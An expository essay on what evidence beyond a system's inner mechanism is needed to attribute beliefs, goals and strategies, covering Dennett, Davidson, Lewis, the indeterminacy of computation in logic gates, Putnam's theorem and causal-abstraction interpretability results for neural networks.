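# What evidence beyond its inner mechanism is needed to attribute beliefs, goals and strategies to a system

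## What it means to attribute a belief, a goal or a strategy

To attribute a belief, a goal or a strategy to a system is to claim that the system has it, for example that a dog expects its dinner, that a chess program is trying to capture its opponent's bishop, or that a language model believes that Paris is the capital of France. People make such attributions, mostly to one another, to explain and predict behaviour. Every system also has a mechanism, meaning its inner parts, states and causal steps as an engineer or a physiologist would describe them, without saying what they are about. Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about whether knowing the mechanism is enough to attribute beliefs and goals. Some hold that you could, at least in principle, work out what a system believes and wants from a complete account of its mechanism. Others hold that you would also need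 facts about its behaviour, its surroundings or its history. The dispute is older than modern AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from philosophers of the 1960s and 1970s who used examples such as translators and chess computers.

### Concepts, contents and attitudes

Beliefs and desires are among the states that philosophers call propositional attitudes. Each is an attitude toward a proposition, such as that the earth moves, which Galileo believed and others may have feared. The proposition is the state's content, meaning what the state is about or represents as true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts the attitudes by their direction of fit. A belief succeeds when it matches the world, while a desire succeeds when the world comes to match it, so a desire isn't mistaken just because it is unsatisfied.

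Content alone therefore never shows what a system believes or is trying to do. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this point to research that explains AI systems by their inner workings. If researchers find that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a network, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so they need to identify the whole proposition. Even then, they need to know how the system is using it. A system that represents a war may believe that the war has broken out, may have it as a goal, or may be supposing it to work out what would follow. Similarly, a system that represents lenders as often turning down members of some group may be recording an existing injustice or trying to bring one about.

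Attitudes also come in degrees, and many are inactive most of the time. A credence is a degree of belief, so someone with credence 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of rain. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, although the belief is inactive. Chalmers places such standing beliefs in a neural network's weights (the connection strengths set by training) and active judgements in its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it handles a particular input). A researcher who looks only at the activations during one task will therefore miss most of what the system believes, if it believes anything.

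Whether AI systems can believe anything is a separate dispute. Chalmers avoids it by attributing "generalized" propositional attitudes, which explain action as beliefs and goals do but don't require a mind. A thermostat has them in a small way, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Attributing these attitudes still requires evidence, such as a reason to think the thermostat represents the temperature of the room rather than the bend in its own metal strip.

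A strategy is a way of choosing actions that serves a goal across many situations, so attributing one takes more evidence than attributing a single attitude. Chalmers imagines a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. In his chess example, the log lists a goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, a goal of making that move, and then the move. These entries explain one action. They don't establish whether the program would attack with its queen in other positions, and attributing a strategy to it means making a claim about those positions too.

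### The chess computer and the three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways, which he called stances, for a person playing chess against a computer to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the input energy through the circuits until the machine prints its move. Dennett thought this would work in principle but was hopeless in practice. It is, however, the only stance from which anyone can predict a breakdown. From the design stance, the player relies on knowing the program and assumes that each part will work as designed, whether it is a transistor or a whole routine that generates moves and tests their consequences. From the intentional stance, the player works out the most rational move, given the goals of chess, the rules and the information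 the machine has, and expects the machine to make that move.

All three stances should yield the same prediction when nothing goes wrong, but they fail in different circumstances. The design stance fails if a wire is loose. The intentional stance fails if the program is badly written, or if the person predicting its move is too weak a player to work out the best one. In 1971 Dennett judged that the best chess programs had already grown too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that the only manageable method left was to treat the machine as a rational opponent.

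The intentional stance requires more than a list of the data a machine holds. Dennett gives the example of a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. In a sense he possesses the information in it, but not in a sense that would explain anything he does. An observer also can't determine beliefs one at a time. A mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will run to the cheese. To infer from this where the mouse believes the cheese is, the observer must assume that it wants cheese, and to infer that it wants cheese, the observer must assume that it knows where the cheese is. Dennett accepted this circularity. He thought that, for living things, attributions are anchored by the creature's needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well, so even this approach relies on a fact about the creature's history.

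At first Dennett drew few conclusions from a successful prediction. He called the choice of stance "pragmatic", since one person could take the intentional stance as a computer's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairer. Calling the computer's states "beliefs" or "belief-analogues" made no difference to the predictions. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. The requirement that the predictions be voluminous matters because Dennett admits that the stance also yields predictions about clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician had described to him as always wanting the best way to ground.

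### What kind of thing a belief is

Dennett placed his later claim about belief between two views. On the first, asking whether someone believes there is milk in the fridge is like asking whether she has a virus. There is a fact inside her, outsiders make educated guesses about it from her behaviour, and a sufficiently advanced brain science could overrule every guess. On the second, it is like asking whether she has style or talent, and the answer depends partly on the questioner's interests. Dennett drew on both, arguing that belief is an objective matter but that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can discern it, and only the success of the resulting predictions can confirm it.

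Jerry Fodor gave the virus-like picture its most influential form. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states his view, an organism has an attitude to the proposition P if and only if it stands in the right computational relation to an inner representation that means that P. To believe that the earth moves is to have something in one's head that means that the earth moves and functions as a belief, and behaviour is a symptom of it. Fodor thought the representation had the structure of a sentence, although others who share his general view think some representations are more like maps. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, notes that this picture needs two theories, one of what gives a representation its meaning and another of what puts it in the "belief box" rather than the "desire box". Evidence about meaning might come from the representation's causal links with the world,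 the inferences it enters into or, on the view called teleosemantics, what selection, design or training shaped it to do. Evidence about which box it is in comes from what the rest of the system does with it.

Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other states, and do not require a sentence-like representation in the head. David Lewis took the relevant roles from our everyday understanding of how perception, belief, desire and action are related. On Elliott's reading of Lewis, contents are labels that people assign to keep track of positions in a causal network, much as they assign numbers to temperatures. A hot stove does not represent the number 200, and likewise a person may believe that there is milk in the fridge without any separate item in her brain that stands for that belief. A functionalist therefore wants evidence about causal organisation: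 what causes a state, what it causes in combination with other states, and what it would cause under conditions that have never arisen.

What a system believes may depend on how other systems of its kind are organised. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, considers a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. A manufacturing defect in one machine prevents the state from playing its usual role. Someone who examined only that machine would have no reason to think the state stores that number. Lewis holds that it still does, because that is what the state does in 58Cs generally. He says the same of people. A man may believe he is a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in most of his kind. If Lewis is right, a complete record of one specimen's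 mechanism can support the wrong attribution, and the missing evidence lies in other specimens. Lewis recognised a drawback of this view, that what one man believes depends, to a limited extent, on what causes what in other people.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The main evidence is therefore the fit between attribution and behaviour, and the inner workings matter, at most, as a check. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds a strict version of this view in Dennett and in Donald Davidson, on which a subject believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to the subject. Neither philosopher thinks the interpreter has to examine the subject's brain. But Byrne allows that the view could let the interpreter know about inner facts that disqualify a candidate.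 In an example he takes from Christopher Peacocke, a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain, using a vast list of what a typical human would do given each past history and each stimulus. Peacocke denies that the body has any attitudes. Byrne finds that debatable, and it is hard to see how more observation of the body could settle whether it has attitudes.

Locked-in patients pose the opposite problem, because they have beliefs but almost no way of showing them. A president's sycophant may do everything an admirer would do without sharing the admirer's beliefs. Some philosophers, including Eric Schwitzgebel, respond by counting dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. This accommodates the patient, but it gives up much of the appeal of behavioural evidence, which is that anyone can observe it.

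### Three versions of the interpreter's task

Davidson and Lewis both framed the problem of evidence as a task for an imaginary interpreter who starts out knowing nothing about the subject's mind, but they gave that interpreter very different data.

Davidson's interpreter does not know the language of the people she is interpreting. The abstract of *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) excludes detailed information about their beliefs and intentions from her evidence. A typical piece of evidence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, is that a speaker holds "Es regnet" true at a given time if and only if it is raining near the speaker at that time. What a speaker holds true depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, so the interpreter faces two unknowns at once. She settles the beliefs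 first by a principle of charity, assuming that the speaker is rational and believes more or less what she would believe in those surroundings. When it is raining, she assumes the speaker believes that it is raining, and she works out the meaning of the words from there.

Chalmers describes Davidson's interpreter as restricted to behaviour. That is accurate only if "behaviour" includes the circumstances in which it takes place, such as the weather. The interpreter also starts out knowing that speakers hold certain sentences true, and holding a sentence true is already an attitude. Byrne thinks Davidson's own principles should have required her to work that out too, from sounds and bodily movements.

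Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter far more evidence. His interpreter knows everything about Karl as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs and emits, the mass and charge of every particle in him, his physical history, and what would have happened to him had things gone differently. From this the interpreter must "solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs and desires and the meanings of his sentences. The physical description does not include Karl's attitudes, so the interpreter needs principles for inferring them, and Lewis draws six from common sense. His principle of charity, in its refined version, requires that some single method of learning from experience would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his.

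Another of the six, the rationalization principle, requires that the attributed attitudes give Karl good reasons for what his body does. Lewis hoped to state it in terms of decision theory. If C(o | b) is Karl's degree of belief that outcome o will come about given behaviour b, and U(o) is how strongly he desires o, then the expected utility of b is

EU(b) = Σ C(o | b) × U(o),

summed over the possible outcomes. Whatever Karl actually does must score at least as high as any alternative open to him. Say his arm goes up at a kerb. A Karl who wants a taxi and thinks a raised arm will probably stop one satisfies the principle, and a Karl who wants above all to go unnoticed, and knows that a raised arm attracts attention, does not. Behaviour in this context means raw movement. That Karl's fingers follow a certain path is part of the data; that he is signing a cheque is not, because signing already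 involves an intention.

Lewis relies on more than the mechanism. His data include Karl's movements, dispositions and past, and both principles draw on them. Elliott restates the problem more broadly, also allowing facts about Karl's environment and evolutionary ancestry.

Chalmers's version replaces the physical facts with computational ones. For an artificial neural network, these are its structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and history. He adds relevant environmental facts because, according to externalism about content, what a state is about depends partly on things outside the system. Nobody will know all the physical facts about Lewis's Karl, but developers can know nearly all the computational facts about a network and can find out what it would do under altered conditions. They lack an agreed set of principles for working out its attitudes from those facts, and Chalmers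 concedes that nobody has close to a complete theory of this kind. Some of the computational facts may also be impossible to determine, because no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running.

### What makes an attribution true and what justifies it

Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question "how do the facts determine these facts?", and he was emphatic that he was not describing a real-life task of finding out about Karl. His question is about what makes an attribution true, which is different from what gives anyone good reason to accept it. For example, a thermometer reading gives a parent good reason to think that a child has a fever, but the reading is not what makes it true that the child has one.

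Someone can therefore hold that mechanism fixes the facts and still need behaviour to discover them. Suppose a person's brain state alone settles whether she believes there is milk in the fridge. A scan will reveal the belief only to someone who knows which brain state to look for. To learn that, researchers would have to scan people they already had reason to think held the belief, because those people had gone to the fridge for milk or said there was some. Chalmers remarks that what little thought logging exists for humans rests largely on behaviour, and occasionally on known correlations between brain states and attitudes. Behaviour is still needed when the mechanism is open to inspection. Every move of Dennett's chess computer follows from its program, but its opponent still learns its goals by playing against it.

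An interpretationist who holds that actual and possible behaviour settles what a system believes can consistently have good reason to read its code. Nobody can observe a system in every situation, and the code may show what it would do in untested ones. A researcher's choice of method is therefore a poor guide to her view of what beliefs are.

In Byrne's strict form of interpretationism, a system has a belief if and only if an ideal interpreter would attribute that belief to it. This ties the truth of an attribution to its justification more tightly than rival views do, since an ideal interpreter's verdict cannot be wrong. But Byrne warns against taking the formula as an account of what a belief consists in, because "if and only if" runs in both directions and the interpreter has beliefs of her own.

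The distinction between the two questions also matters when two incompatible attributions fit equally well. If they fit all the evidence collected so far, which philosophers call underdetermination, the sensible response is to collect more, but if they fit all the facts there are, there may be nothing further to know. Lewis accepted some indeterminacy where no attribution satisfies every principle perfectly and several compromises do about equally well. But he did not accept that two quite different sets of beliefs and desires could both satisfy every principle perfectly. He would take a proof that they could as showing only that a principle was missing. He called this a credo and offered no argument that the missing principle must exist.

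All of these interpreters also take their starting data for granted. Chalmers's interpreter starts from the algorithm the system is running, but philosophers dispute whether a machine's physical states determine which algorithm that is, because the same states may fit several programs.

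## Why one physical system can be described as running several programs

One way to attribute beliefs and goals to a machine is to work out from its physical states which program it is running, and then ask what a system running that program believes and wants. Functionalists have reason to favor this method, because a program describes what causes each state and what each state causes. But the first step can fail even for a device with two inputs and one output, because two different programs can fit equally well with a complete table of what the device does.

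### The AND/OR gate

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Its voltages fall into either a low range of 0.2–0.7 V or a high range of 1.0–1.5 V, and its output is high only when both inputs are high. To say which logical function the gate computes, an engineer has to decide which range stands for true.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means true | If low means true |
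|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

A logic gate that outputs a high voltage exactly when both its inputs are high can be described as computing either AND or OR. If high voltage means true, the gate computes AND, because its output is true only when both inputs are true. If low voltage means true, it computes OR, because its output is true whenever at least one input is. No fact about the gate on its own makes it an AND gate rather than an OR gate, which Fresco and colleagues call the indeterminacy of computation. They credit the engineer Ralph Slutz with essentially the same example in about 1950.

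Some circuits compute the same function whichever voltage means true. AND and OR are duals, which means that exchanging true and false throughout the truth table for one produces the table for the other. A function is self-dual if the exchange leaves its table unchanged. Negation is self-dual, since a gate that always outputs the opposite of its input computes negation either way. A three-input majority vote is also self-dual, and so is any circuit built entirely from self-dual parts.

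Self-dual functions are rare, however. There are 2^(2^n) logical functions of n inputs, of which 2^(2^(n−1)) are self-dual, so the self-dual share is

2^(2^(n−1)) / 2^(2^n) = 1 / 2^(2^(n−1)).

Of the 16 logical functions with two inputs, only 4 stay the same when 0 and 1 are swapped in both the inputs and the output, and each of those 4 ignores one of its inputs. With five inputs, the proportion falls to one function in 65,536. Fresco and colleagues use this result to argue that indeterminacy is not confined to very small devices, although they have proved it only for logical functions and for one restricted class of circuits.

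The problem also arises for devices whose voltages vary smoothly. A box whose output voltage is the sum of its two input voltages can be described as adding or, if the voltages stand for logarithms, as multiplying. Inputs of 1 V and 2 V give an output of 3 V, which an engineer can read as 1 + 2 = 3 or, taking each voltage as the base-2 logarithm of a number, as 2 × 4 = 8. Slide rules use the same principle, with the user adding two lengths to read off a product.

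Fresco and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a neurone that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. Fabrizio Gabbiani and other neuroscientists spent more than twenty years studying how this neurone combines two signals, one for how large the object looks and one for how fast it is growing. Simple addition did not fit the neurone's firing rates. The evidence favoured the view that the neurone as a whole multiplies the signals. It does this by compressing them into approximate logarithms in the input branches, adding them where the branches merge, and reversing the compression where it generates its output. The junction where the branches merge is like the box. Fresco and colleagues hold that it still computes both functions, one of which the surrounding parts use. Neuroscientists needed experiments to find out what the whole neurone does. But if Fresco and colleagues are right,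 more evidence about the junction alone would not show that it computes one function rather than the other, because it computes both.

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, distinguish the choice of which voltages to count as the same from the later choice of what those voltages stand for. Shagrir's example is a circuit with three voltage levels: low (1–2 V), medium (3–4 V) and high (5–6 V). Its output is low when both inputs are low, high when both are high, and medium in every other case. Even if everyone agrees that high means true and low means false, the circuit computes OR if an engineer groups medium with high, and AND if she groups it with low. This ambiguity is harder to dismiss as a matter of labels than the one created by swapping true and false. Gualtiero Piccinini, who explains computation in terms of mechanisms and their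 functions, calls that swap "a purely observer-dependent maneuver", but he accepts that finding the right grouping is a real problem.

### What could decide between the descriptions

People who build a gate into a larger machine rarely doubt what it computes, because they know what it is connected to. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir imagines a gate that receives signals from two touch sensors on a robot arm's grasping surface and controls whether the arm moves. The gate's output is high if at least one input is high. In the first set-up, a high voltage signals pressure. The arm moves if either sensor detects pressure, so the natural explanation is that the gate computes OR. In the second set-up, the gate and its table of voltages are the same, but a low voltage signals pressure. The arm now moves only if both sensors detect pressure, so the natural explanation is that the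 gate computes AND.

The set-up affects what the gate's states represent. In the first set-up, a high output means that something is touching at least one side of the surface, while in the second it means that at least one side is free of pressure. An observer who recorded every voltage inside the gate, but nothing outside it, could not tell which of these a high output meant.

Shagrir answers that which program a system runs depends on what its states represent. The gate computes OR in the first set-up because its high voltages represent pressure, and AND in the second because its low voltages do. If so, inferring content from the program is circular, because you would have to know what some of the states represent before you could say which program they were running. The circularity may be limited, though. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational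 Explanation*, start from inputs and outputs whose content is already settled, and derive the content of the states in between from their place in the algorithm. The robot arm's mechanism doesn't settle what the sensor voltages and the arm's movements represent, but someone who knows that can work out the rest from the wiring.

Other philosophers think that the gate's function and surroundings can settle what it computes without appeal to content. Piccinini looks only at a system's immediate surroundings, which for an animal are its sensory receptors and muscle fibres. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, argue that we sometimes have to look further. They connect the three-level circuit to an arm that swings by less than 45 degrees, by 45 to 90, or by more than 90. The voltages and swings are the same whether the circuit is computing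 AND or OR, so a scientist can't tell from them whether a medium swing counts as moving. Piccinini would say that a system usually performs the largest task it can, so the circuit computes a function with three values. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf doubt this, because engineers often install components that can do more than the job requires, and evolution doesn't guarantee an efficient design.

Their own proposal is to look beyond the mechanism, at what the system is for. They describe an imaginary plankton with two light receptors. It drifts when both receptors are in the dark, swims upwards when both receive bright light, and swims sideways in all other cases. When the plankton is looking for food near the surface, only the upward movement counts, and its visual system computes AND. When it is getting away from competitors, swimming in either direction works, and the system computes OR. What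 a system is for may depend on how natural selection shaped its ancestors. The example shows how function could decide between the two descriptions, but it is less clear that we need to choose one. A biologist could predict every movement from a list of the plankton's three responses to light, and the list would leave out only what the movements achieve.

Some philosophers deny that there is anything to settle. Joe Dewhurst identifies a computation by the system's physical properties, such as its actual voltages, and according to Shagrir, Colin Klein also leaves true and false out of the theory of computation. On this view, AND and OR are two labels for one structure. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf object that Dewhurst's version has odd results. It implies that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one compute different functions, as do two electrical AND gates that work at different voltages,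 while some AND gates compute the same function as some OR gates. Shagrir adds that dropping true and false does not settle how to group the system's physical states. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf accept the indeterminacy and see no need to remove it. They speculate that brains exploit it by having one structure serve several purposes, but they offer no evidence for this.

In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), as Shagrir summarises the book, Frances Egan holds that a system's computational structure and the mathematical function it computes are both real. Egan treats everyday contents such as "pressure on the left side" as a gloss, an interpretation added to the computational theory rather than part of it. Shagrir objects that if such contents decide whether the gate computes OR or AND, the description of the computation must be partly a gloss too. Egan answers in *Reply to Oron Shagrir*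 that the two set-ups differ causally. Pressing a sensor sends a high voltage in one and a low voltage in the other, which explains when the arm moves without mentioning what represents what. Egan thinks the gate's computational description is determinate once its behaviour at each voltage is specified.

Egan seems right that an engineer could explain the arm's movements from the wiring alone. But the voltage a sensor sends when something presses it is a fact about the sensor, and no table of the gate's own behaviour includes it. Egan grants that external facts play a part, so both philosophers look outside the gate. They disagree about whether what they find there includes representations or only causes.

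### Putnam's theorem and Chalmers's reply

The gate fits only a few descriptions. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) for a much more extreme conclusion, that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. An open system is anything its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

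The proof depends on defining the states after the event. Light and gravity from outside keep changing the rock, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B, and over four minutes the rock goes through the physical states r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. It does so lawfully, because the laws of physics that take the rock from r1 to r2 and from r3 to r4 ensure that A leads to B. The same method works for any run of any automaton, since each minute brings a new physical state to pair with the next step. John Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If Putnam is right, functionalism faces a serious problem, because a rock would have the functional organisation of every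 possible mind.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails because its standard for implementing a program is too weak. Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock actually did, but a program also determines what would have happened under other conditions. For example, a chess program that responded to one opening would have responded differently to another. An implementation has to support such counterfactuals, and nothing in Putnam's construction ensures that the rock does. Chalmers also used automata whose states have several components. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the program's rules require. Very few systems meet these conditions for any given complex program.

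In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended the weaker claim, against Chalmers, that every open system implements the trace of an automaton (one particular run of it) over a limited period. This may trouble someone who thinks that going through the right sequence of states is sufficient for having a mind. But it doesn't help to attribute a strategy, because a strategy has to cover situations that never arose.

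Chalmers's requirements rule out the rock, but they don't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR. The gate has a separate channel for each input, and its table covers every combination of inputs, including any that it never receives. Even when both inputs are low, it is true that if both had been high, the output would have been high. If high means true, this is what AND requires when both inputs are true. If low means true, it is what OR requires when both are false. Every counterfactual about the voltages can be translated in both ways, so the gate meets the requirements under both descriptions or under neither. Papayannopoulos and colleagues make the same point about the different ways of grouping three voltage levels, all of which meet Chalmers's constraints. They note that Chalmers accepts that some systems perform more than one computation and doesn't find this alarming. It doesn't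 undermine his aim of avoiding the conclusion that rocks have minds, but it is more of a problem for someone who wants to know whether a high voltage means that something is touching the arm.

### The same problem in neural networks

Researchers who try to explain neural networks face a practical version of this dispute. In one method, causal abstraction, they propose a simple algorithm that might explain how a network does a task, then look for states in the network that correspond to the algorithm's variables. For example, the task might be to answer "yes" if two pairs of objects are both matched or both unmatched, and "no" otherwise. The algorithm might check whether each pair matches, then compare the two results. To test whether some part of the network stores the result for the first pair, researchers run the network on one set of objects, replace that part's value with its value from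 a run on other objects, and see whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The test therefore covers the kind of counterfactual that Chalmers thought was missing from Putnam's argument.

Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurones, so researchers apply a mathematical map that redescribes the network's activations, for example by rotating the axes along which they are measured, and make the replacement in the redescribed version. They have to decide how complicated a map to allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers set no limit, they can map any network to any algorithm, given five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input, and every output must be producible from some state of every layer. The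 network must also have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order and give the right answers on the task.

The proof partly resembles Putnam's. If a layer preserves all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover that input. Each possible output also has some layer state that produces it, so the map can pick out a state that yields the answer the algorithm calls for. Much of the computation then takes place in the map, and very little of it depends on how the network normally reaches its answers. Geiger and colleagues regard the result as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, because the mappings respect causes and counterfactuals. Under their definition of implementation, if the maps are unrestricted, every network that meets the proof's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task.

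Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. They used language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a task that requires the model to complete a sentence with the right name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next name should be Juana. The two smallest models never learned to do this. Yet with a complicated map, the researchers got 100% accuracy on the replacement test from models whose parameters were still random. Since those models had learned nothing, the score can't be evidence that they were using the algorithm to solve the task.

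A system can fit several programs even without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check the possible explanations one by one. One network had two hidden layers of three neurones each and computed exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of the network's neurones and connections, that could each do the whole task perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as an arrangement of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed the replacement test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

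These counts leave out the AND/OR problem, because Méloux and colleagues treated interpretations that differed only by swapping 0 and 1 as the same. The counts also grew with the size of the network, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurones to five. No network of any size had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after about four tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either, and Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should reject a quite different explanation merely because it uses one more node.

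These are toy networks, and nobody can carry out such a search on a large language model. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, which suggests that the problem doesn't disappear with size. They also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each one lets researchers predict and control the network. That may be enough for engineering, but it is less satisfactory if the explanations are supposed to show what a system believes, because two algorithms with different intermediate steps may imply that the system holds different beliefs along the way.

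### Which restrictions on the maps help

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the space of activations but not bend it. The proof that any network fits any algorithm then no longer applies. Linear maps also gave more believable results in the experiment with names. They came close to a perfect score only once the largest model had been fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this into a formal argument for linear maps. Networks may store some information nonlinearly, and a researcher who allows only linear maps will miss it.

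A linear map can also match a network to an algorithm that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, invented a rule of grammar on which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so that "the man" goes with "is" and "the woman" with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but they found a linear map under which changing the subject's gender inside a language model changed which verb was more likely. The model has one direction in its activations that separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another that pushes the verb towards singular or plural. The map connected these two directions, although the model itself didn't use that connection.

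Nobody would propose that rule in earnest, but researchers had taken the second example seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Sutter and colleagues found a linear map that seemed to locate this carried one in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. When they replaced its value with the value from a sum with no carry, the model answered 81 instead of 91. They then removed the two dimensions of activation that the map had picked out. The model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before, and removing two random dimensions made no difference either. The model could evidently add without the dimensions the map had picked out. This is strong evidence that it hadn't been using them, though not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

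*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three further restrictions. Each variable in the algorithm should correspond to a separate group of parts. Researchers should penalise maps that ignore causal influences in the system, and they should change several variables at once as well as one at a time. These measures make contrived maps harder to construct but, according to the paper, don't exclude all of them.

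Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the permissive definition of implementation and be stricter about what counts as a good explanation. They accept that even a contrived map gives researchers control over a network, and they count that as implementation in a minimal sense. But such a map may not predict the network's behaviour in new cases. If a child who has seen only shapes and faces really solves the matching task by comparing two judgements of sameness, she should also manage with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A map that fits only the cases used to construct it gives no reason to expect this. The experiment with names supports their view. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a complicated map using one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low.

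Testing new cases can therefore reveal that a map was made to fit the old ones. It can't settle whether the AND/OR gate computes AND or OR, because both descriptions predict the same voltage for every possible input. To choose between them, an investigator has to find out what the gate is connected to.

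## What complete records of a mechanism reveal when its task is unknown

An investigator can know how every part of a device is connected and every step it goes through, yet still not understand what it is doing. Dennett (1992) illustrates this in *Two Black Boxes* with a fable about scientists who can trace each causal step from a button to a light but can't say what the steps have in common. Researchers have since met real versions of the problem in a computer chip and in the brains of flies. The records in the fable and those of the chip are complete, but a wiring diagram of a brain leaves out much of the mechanism, including how strongly one neurone affects another.

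### The two black boxes

A copper wire links two large boxes, A and B. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Pressing *a* makes the red light flash and pressing *b* makes the green light flash. The amber light never seems to flash. Cutting the wire stops the flashing, so the scientists studying the boxes examine the signal it carries. Each press sends a string of 10,000 ones and zeros, and the string is different every time. The scientists had expected a simple signal, such as a low voltage for *a* and a high one for *b*.

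The scientists open box B and find an ordinary supercomputer with a huge program and a huge database. They can trace any string through it to the light it turns on, but they can't predict which light a new string will turn on without running it through box B or simulating the box by hand. If they change even one bit of a string from box A, the amber light nearly always flashes, as it does for almost any random string. Box A contains a different supercomputer, which uses a clock to select parts of its memory, so it practically never sends the same string twice. About once in a billion trials, the string from button *a* turns on the green light or the string from button *b* turns on the red one. Although the scientists can explain every individual flash, they can't explain why nearly all the strings from one button turn on the same light.

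The programmers who built the boxes, Al and Bo, then explain how they work. Each had spent years filling a database with true statements on many subjects, and had added a program that deduced further statements from them. Button *a* makes box A choose a statement that is true according to its database, translate it into English and send it in ASCII, a standard code for text. Button *b* makes it send one that is false according to its database. Box B translates the sentence into its internal language and checks it against its own database. It flashes red for true, green for false and amber for anything that isn't a well-formed English sentence. The lights nearly always match the buttons because the two databases contain roughly the same truths, and occasional disagreements between them would explain the exceptions.

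After this, anyone can produce a red string by typing "Whales don't fly", or a green one by typing "New York is the capital of Spain". The explanation also implies that some strings will switch from one light to the other, although the scientists had always found that a string turned on the same light however often they sent it. Philosophers in the story write a sentence which says that box B has received it fewer than 101 times. Its string turns on the red light the first hundred times and the green light from then on.

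### Whether the content is real

Dennett's moral is that nobody could explain the regularity without using terms such as "true" and "believes". Some philosophers in the fable object that being red is not the same as being true in English, because some truths would take millions of bits to write out and some statements in the databases have since turned out to be false. They suggest that a red string is a fairly short English sentence that box B "believes". Critics find faults in this definition too, and Al and Bo reply that nobody has a better one. The philosophers' correction helps Dennett, because if the light depends on what box B's database says, even where the database is wrong, it behaves more like a sign of belief than of fact.

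Other philosophers in the fable accept that the pattern predicts the lights but deny that it is causal. The reply is that pressing *a* causes the red light to flash just as turning a key causes a car to start. If the wire had carried just a high or a low voltage, everyone would have agreed that pressing the button was the cause. Dennett says in a note that the fable is an answer to critics who thought his earlier work made content epiphenomenal, meaning that it had no effects.

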